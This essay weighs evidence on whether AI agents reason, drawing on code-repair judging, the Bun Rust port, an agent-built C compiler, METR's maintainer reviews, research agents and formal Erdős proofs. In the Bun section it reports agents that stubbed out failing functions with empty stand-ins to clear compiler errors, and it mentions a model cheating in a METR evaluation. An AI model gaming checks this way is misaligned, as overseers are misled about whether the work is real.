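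One pair of repairs concerned how Django prints two-digit years for dates before the year 1000. The first repair called a function named format, and the second used different Python notation. With Python's built-in format function, both would print the same digits. Under the ordinary instructions, the agent assumed the first repair called that built-in function and declared the repairs equivalent. Under the stricter instructions, it searched the file and found that Django defines its own format function there. That function expects a date, not a number, so the first repair would crash.

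A template would produce the wrong answer, since the name `format` nearly always refers to the built-in function. To get the right answer, the agent had to find a fact about this file and use it to overrule the usual meaning. That meets the working definition of reasoning better than most successful repairs do, because the agent had no test result showing that its first assumption was wrong. The researchers instructed it to trace the code, but they gave the same instructions for every pair and did not mention `format`.

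Memory probably doesn't explain the improvement. The repairs and their test results were public, so the model could have seen some of them in training. But the same model worked under both sets of instructions, and anything it remembered should have helped equally under both.

In a second experiment, Ugare and Chandra compared 200 repairs by another agent, half of them correct, with the maintainers' fixes. Under the stricter instructions, Opus 4.5 judged 93% of all 200 repairs correctly. It reached 86% in a single response without exploring the repository, and a simple measure of how similar each repair's text was to the maintainers' fix reached 73%. Many of these cases were therefore easy, so the 170 hard pairs are better evidence.

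An agent that misjudges seven repairs in 100 can't offer the guarantee a sound critic does, so Kambhampati's case for outside critics still holds where a mistake would be serious. His stronger claim, that models can't verify at all, fits these results poorly, although the agent was judging other agents' repairs rather than its own.

The remaining mistakes look partly like pattern matching. In some cases, the agent assumed what a function did without following the code. When the source of an outside library was missing, it guessed from function names. The stricter instructions also helped less when the agent had to find a bug itself. With them, Opus 4.5 located every faulty passage within five guesses for 48% of 90 Java bugs, up from 43% without them. They didn't help Claude Sonnet 4.5.

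Ugare and Chandra scored only the final verdicts, and an agent can reach a correct verdict through a faulty argument. *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (2025) checked the arguments by translating an agent's steps into formal statements and having a conventional program verify them. On 20 problems about programs that might use a variable before giving it a value, the checker confirmed the agent's reasoning in 13. It didn't confirm the other seven, which could mean that the reasoning was wrong or that the translation didn't capture it.

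## Long projects with and without a reliable check

In nearly all the software experiments so far, a program could score the result, even when the agent never saw the score. If the verifier supplies the reasoning, as the assisted version of the thesis holds, agents should succeed on long projects when a reliable check guides them and fail without one. Several projects from 2026 help test this. In one, agents translated half a million lines of code, with a test suite of more than a million assertions to catch their mistakes. In another, they did original research that only experts could judge. The projects also differ in how much of the answer already existed, which may matter as much as the check.

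### Moving Bun from Zig to Rust

Bun is a popular program for running JavaScript code. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers release memory by hand. Mistakes in doing this had caused many crashes and memory leaks. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many such mistakes. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how agents running a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, translated all 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days. The work cost about $165,000 at public prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

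Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so his account isn't independent, but there is outside evidence that the new version went into use. In July the programmer Simon Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside his installed copy of Claude Code, which runs on Bun.

The agents started with a complete, working program in Zig. Before the agents wrote any code, Sumner spent about three hours with Claude on a guide that matched Zig patterns to Rust patterns. Agents then made a table of how long each piece of stored data has to stay in memory. Rust needs this information, but Zig code doesn't state it, so the agents had to trace it through the program. Sumner read the results and tried the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448.

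About 50 workflows did the rest, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. In a typical loop, one copy wrote or repaired code, two others looked for faults, and another applied the corrections. The agents worked through about 16,000 errors from the Rust compiler, then moved on to Bun's own test suite, which could run unchanged on the new version because the team had written it in TypeScript. Sumner merged the new code once every test passed on all platforms.

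Sumner watched the output for most of the 11 days, and when something kept going wrong, he had Claude change the loop rather than repairing the code by hand. When he asked for every part of the program to compile, agents replaced functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins. This got rid of the errors but defeated the purpose, much as GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating did in METR's evaluation. Sumner stopped it by telling the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification.

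The port introduced 19 known regressions, things that had worked before and no longer did, and the team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In Zig, for example, the code inside an assertion always runs. One assertion contained a call that the development server needed, and the agents translated it into a Rust form that the compiler removes from release builds. Live reloading then broke in some projects, although test builds still worked.

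A system that matched surface patterns would make this kind of mistake, but an engineer could too. Nineteen known faults are also few for a change that added about a million lines. The port as a whole is weak evidence against the template version of the thesis, because each Zig file supplied the structure and logic of its Rust counterpart. Sumner wanted the result to look like a mechanical translation.

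One bug that the reviewing agents caught is harder to credit to outside checks. The new code handed a data pipe to a library that would close it later, but Rust would free the pipe's memory as soon as the current block of code ended. The library would then use the freed memory and free it again. This code compiled without errors. The reviewing agent, which saw only the changed lines, worked out the order of events and explained the fault. Sumner chose this example from many, and freeing memory twice is a familiar kind of bug. Still, no conventional program had reported a problem, so the inference came from a model.

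### A C compiler from sixteen agents

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini describes having 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler, a program that turns code into instructions for a processor. The agents had no source program to translate. They produced 100,000 lines of Rust in two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, for just under $20,000. The compiler can build the Linux kernel for three families of processor and passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

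Carlini specified the goal and a few design points but not how to carry them out. No agent coordinated the others. Each agent picked its next task, usually the most obvious one, and claimed it by writing a text file. The agents had no internet access, so they couldn't download a solution. But their training data very probably included open-source C compilers and textbooks on writing them, so much of the design could have come from memory.

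Carlini put most of his own effort into the tests and how they reported results. He writes that the check must be "nearly perfect", because otherwise agents will solve the wrong problem. He collected compiler test suites, wrote scripts to build real programs, and added tests when he saw agents making new mistakes.

Carlini also had to step in when the agents reached the Linux kernel. Compiling it is one giant task, so all 16 agents hit the same bug and overwrote one another's repairs. His solution was a program that used GCC, an established compiler, to compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the new compiler to compile the rest. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault lay in the files the new compiler had handled, and further rounds could narrow it down. The agents could then work on different bugs at the same time.

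A person therefore did an important part of the reasoning by finding a way to divide a task that the agents hadn't managed to divide. Supporters of the assisted version can fairly cite this as evidence. The comparison with GCC showed where a fault was, but the agents still had to work out what was wrong in the compiler and fix it.

The agents also failed at some things that a program could check exactly. On common desktop processors, Linux starts in an old 16-bit mode, and the code for this stage has to fit into 32 kilobytes. The agents' compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes, so it calls GCC for this stage instead. The programs it compiles also run less efficiently than those GCC compiles with all optimizations turned off. Toward the end of the project, new features often broke existing ones. Carlini tried hard to remove several of these limits but did not fully succeed.

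The assisted version doesn't easily explain these failures. A computer can measure a file's size perfectly, yet the agents didn't find a solution even with that check. Earlier models had done worse on the same project. Those before Opus 4.5 could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile large real programs. Better tests may explain some of this progress.

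Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) reports that he was generally impressed and concluded that AI makes design and stewardship more important by automating implementation. Tests rarely measure design or stewardship.

### Patches that pass the tests but fail review

METR (2026) compared automatic tests with the judgment of people who maintain the code. Four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. All but 31 of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

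Maintainers don't always agree about what is good enough, so METR also had them review 47 human patches that the projects had previously accepted, and they approved 68%. METR divided each model's approval rate by that figure, so a model with 34% approval would get an adjusted score of 50%. Even after adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that had passed the tests.

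Reviewers rejected some patches because the code was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Those rejections are little evidence about whether the model understood the bug. Other rejected patches broke unrelated code or failed to fix the problem. These matter to the dispute about reasoning because the benchmark counts them as solved, so its scores overstate how many real repairs there are to explain.

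METR doesn't claim to have found a limit on what agents can do. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. METR expects that better prompting could remove many of the faults in style. The main advance from Claude 4 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, which the tests don't measure. This is hard to explain if models only get better at passing the benchmark's tests.

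### Research that only experts can judge

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents research questions with no automatic check on the final result. The questions were the central ones from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, so the agents couldn't have memorized the papers or found them online. One question was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of prediction model has changed in character.

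Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold, with $3,000 for model use, computing power for experiments and full web access. Kirgis and colleagues fixed a bug in the scaffold, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing, but gave no help specific to either question. The original authors graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions, giving one a 2 out of 6 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

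The agents did all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Both sets of authors found the agents' first hypotheses similar to their own early ideas. In the detector project, repeating the experiment on a second model seemed to reverse the agent's finding. The agent had no test suite to detect mistakes, but it checked the statistics and found an error in them.

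The agents did worse at deciding what to do with their results. They abandoned promising ideas after small experiments on artificial or hand-picked data. The personas agent had planned 36 to 48 hours of exploration but stopped after five. The detector agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with about 110 hours left, and then argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy, because a few failed attempts can't show that every attempt would fail.

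The agents had received much the same criticism during the project. Kirgis and colleagues had given them a reviewing subagent, which saw only the finished paper. It noted that finding no effect with six hand-designed statistics does "not establish no advantage" for the method in general. Over many rounds of revision, it never recommended acceptance. The agents narrowed their claims and added caveats in response, but neither abandoned its approach and started again.

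The reviews may have been less perceptive than they look. Both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have seemed just as accurate. The reviews also listed fatal flaws among many minor ones, and the agents treated all of them as equally important.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and saw nearly all the same failures, so a poor match between model and scaffold is unlikely to explain them. But the sample is only two questions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. The core team discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway AI progress is imminent. The team describes the failures as a lack of judgment and creativity, while some of their coauthors see failures of reasoning and logic.

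### Open problems with a proof checker

Nobody knows the answer to an open problem in mathematics, but a program can check a proposed answer. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models on 68 unsolved conjectures posed or popularized by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogs Erdős's problems, chose conjectures whose solution by a person would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

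The conjectures are written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. A model has to prove either the conjecture or its negation. A separate program called Comparator confirms that the submission proves exactly the required statement from standard axioms, and rechecks the whole proof with Lean's core. This prevents cheating, such as redefining a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial. The agents had no network access, only an offline collection of mathematics papers from 2022 and earlier.

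Each model had one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. It also disproved a third conjecture during this run, but the result didn't count because it cost $405. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Adamczewski and Bloom then made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, many with larger budgets. The table covers these and the original run.

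| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the total cost of reaching these five solutions at more than $220,000. The model made another 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining problems and solved none of them.

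All five models had the same proof checker, so the checker can't explain why only one of them succeeded. Guessing and checking also doesn't explain success on every attempt at problems 74 and 126. Even a perfect check doesn't guarantee success, since GPT-6 Astra had the same checker and failed on most of the problems.

Problem 74, for example, concerns networks of points and lines that are almost bipartite, meaning that removing a few lines leaves two groups of points with lines only between the groups. The number of lines to remove may grow with the size of the part of the network considered, but only very slowly. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that coloring such a network so that no two connected points share a color could still require infinitely many colors. GPT-6 Astra proved that three colors are always enough if the number of lines to remove grows slowly enough. Its proof removes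 lines in stages until two colors suffice, then puts them back stage by stage while controlling where the third color appears.

No solution to any of the 68 problems was known in August 2026, so the recall version of the thesis can't explain these results. The model also solved some problems in more than one way. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom think the six disproofs of problem 74 contain three distinct arguments, and the four proofs of problem 126 also contain three.

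The template version is harder to rule out. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that a small change to known methods, missed by everyone, may solve even a famous problem, and that experts need time to tell a new idea from a repackaged one. Most of the problems Bloom chose had received a lot of attention, which makes an overlooked routine solution less likely. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 by October 29, many of them in a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. Those solutions are weaker evidence of success rates, because a developer's announced results don't show how many attempts failed.

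Requiring a formal proof can also hide mathematical ability. An OpenAI model had earlier resolved Erdős's unit distance conjecture with an 18-page proof in ordinary mathematical prose. Others later translated the proof into Lean, which took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result the proof relied on.

Adamczewski and Bloom describe another test, First Proof, in which no program marks the answers. Its problems come from mathematicians who have solved them but never published the solutions. In the second round, expert referees graded written proofs by four AI systems without knowing which system wrote each one. Of the 10 problems, 7 received at least one passing grade. The systems may have used tools to check some of their steps, but they didn't need a formal certificate to succeed.

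People still chose the problems in both tests. Lean can't confirm that a formal statement matches the original question or that the result matters, as SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out about an earlier set of GPT-6 Astra's proofs. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study had to make more of those judgments themselves.

### Reasoning, judgment or training

A missing verifier is not enough to explain the contrast. The assisted version is correct that many failures occurred where the checks were weak. But agents also failed at tasks with excellent checks, such as the 32-kilobyte limit and most of the Erdős problems, and they succeeded at some tasks without such checks. The research agents even broke NeurIPS's nine-page limit, which they could have checked by counting pages.

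The projects also differed too much to serve as a controlled experiment. The Bun agents had a program to translate, a far larger budget and an engineer watching them. Opus 4.8 is a later model than the one that wrote the compiler, so a weaker model doesn't explain the poor research. Both Opus agents left more than half of their budget for model use unspent, so a lack of money doesn't explain it either.

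The detector agent concluded from six failures that success was impossible in general, which may show a lack of reasoning. But the reviewing subagent pointed out this gap in the argument, and a model that can find the gap but doesn't act on it seems to have a different problem. Still, reviewers often complain of too little evidence, so a model could produce that criticism from a template.

Poor judgment about goals could explain why the agents treated fatal and minor criticisms alike, and why they stopped before their papers met their own standard. It could also explain the empty functions in the Bun project. But it doesn't explain why the research agents ignored explicit instructions about page limits and time for exploration. Kirgis and colleagues attribute that to agents losing track of instructions over a long run.

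A third explanation is that models can be trained with automatic rewards on code and mathematics but not on research projects. If so, they should do well in software and mathematics even when nothing checks their output while they work. The First Proof results fit this prediction, and so does the small drop in performance that Lin and colleagues found when they banned coding agents from running tests. But those tasks also had clearly defined goals, so the results fit the judgment explanation equally well. The two explanations may be connected, if models lack judgment because nobody has trained them on work that requires it.

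The detector question would make a good experiment, because a program could score a detector on hidden data with known changes. One group of agents could get that score as they worked. A second could get no score, but an expert would tell them which flaws were fatal without suggesting fixes. A third would work unaided. If only the score helped, the assisted version would gain support. If the expert's advice helped about as much as the score, the agents had mainly lacked judgment about goals. If neither helped, even though the second group knew what was wrong, a lack of reasoning would become the more likely explanation.

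Testing the training explanation would require a new model. Developers could train it on research projects in several fields, with experts' grades as the reward, and then have it work without help on a question from a field left out of training. If it designed adequate experiments and abandoned failing approaches there, the weakness of earlier models would have come largely from what they had practiced. If it improved only in the fields it had trained on, that would favor the template version.
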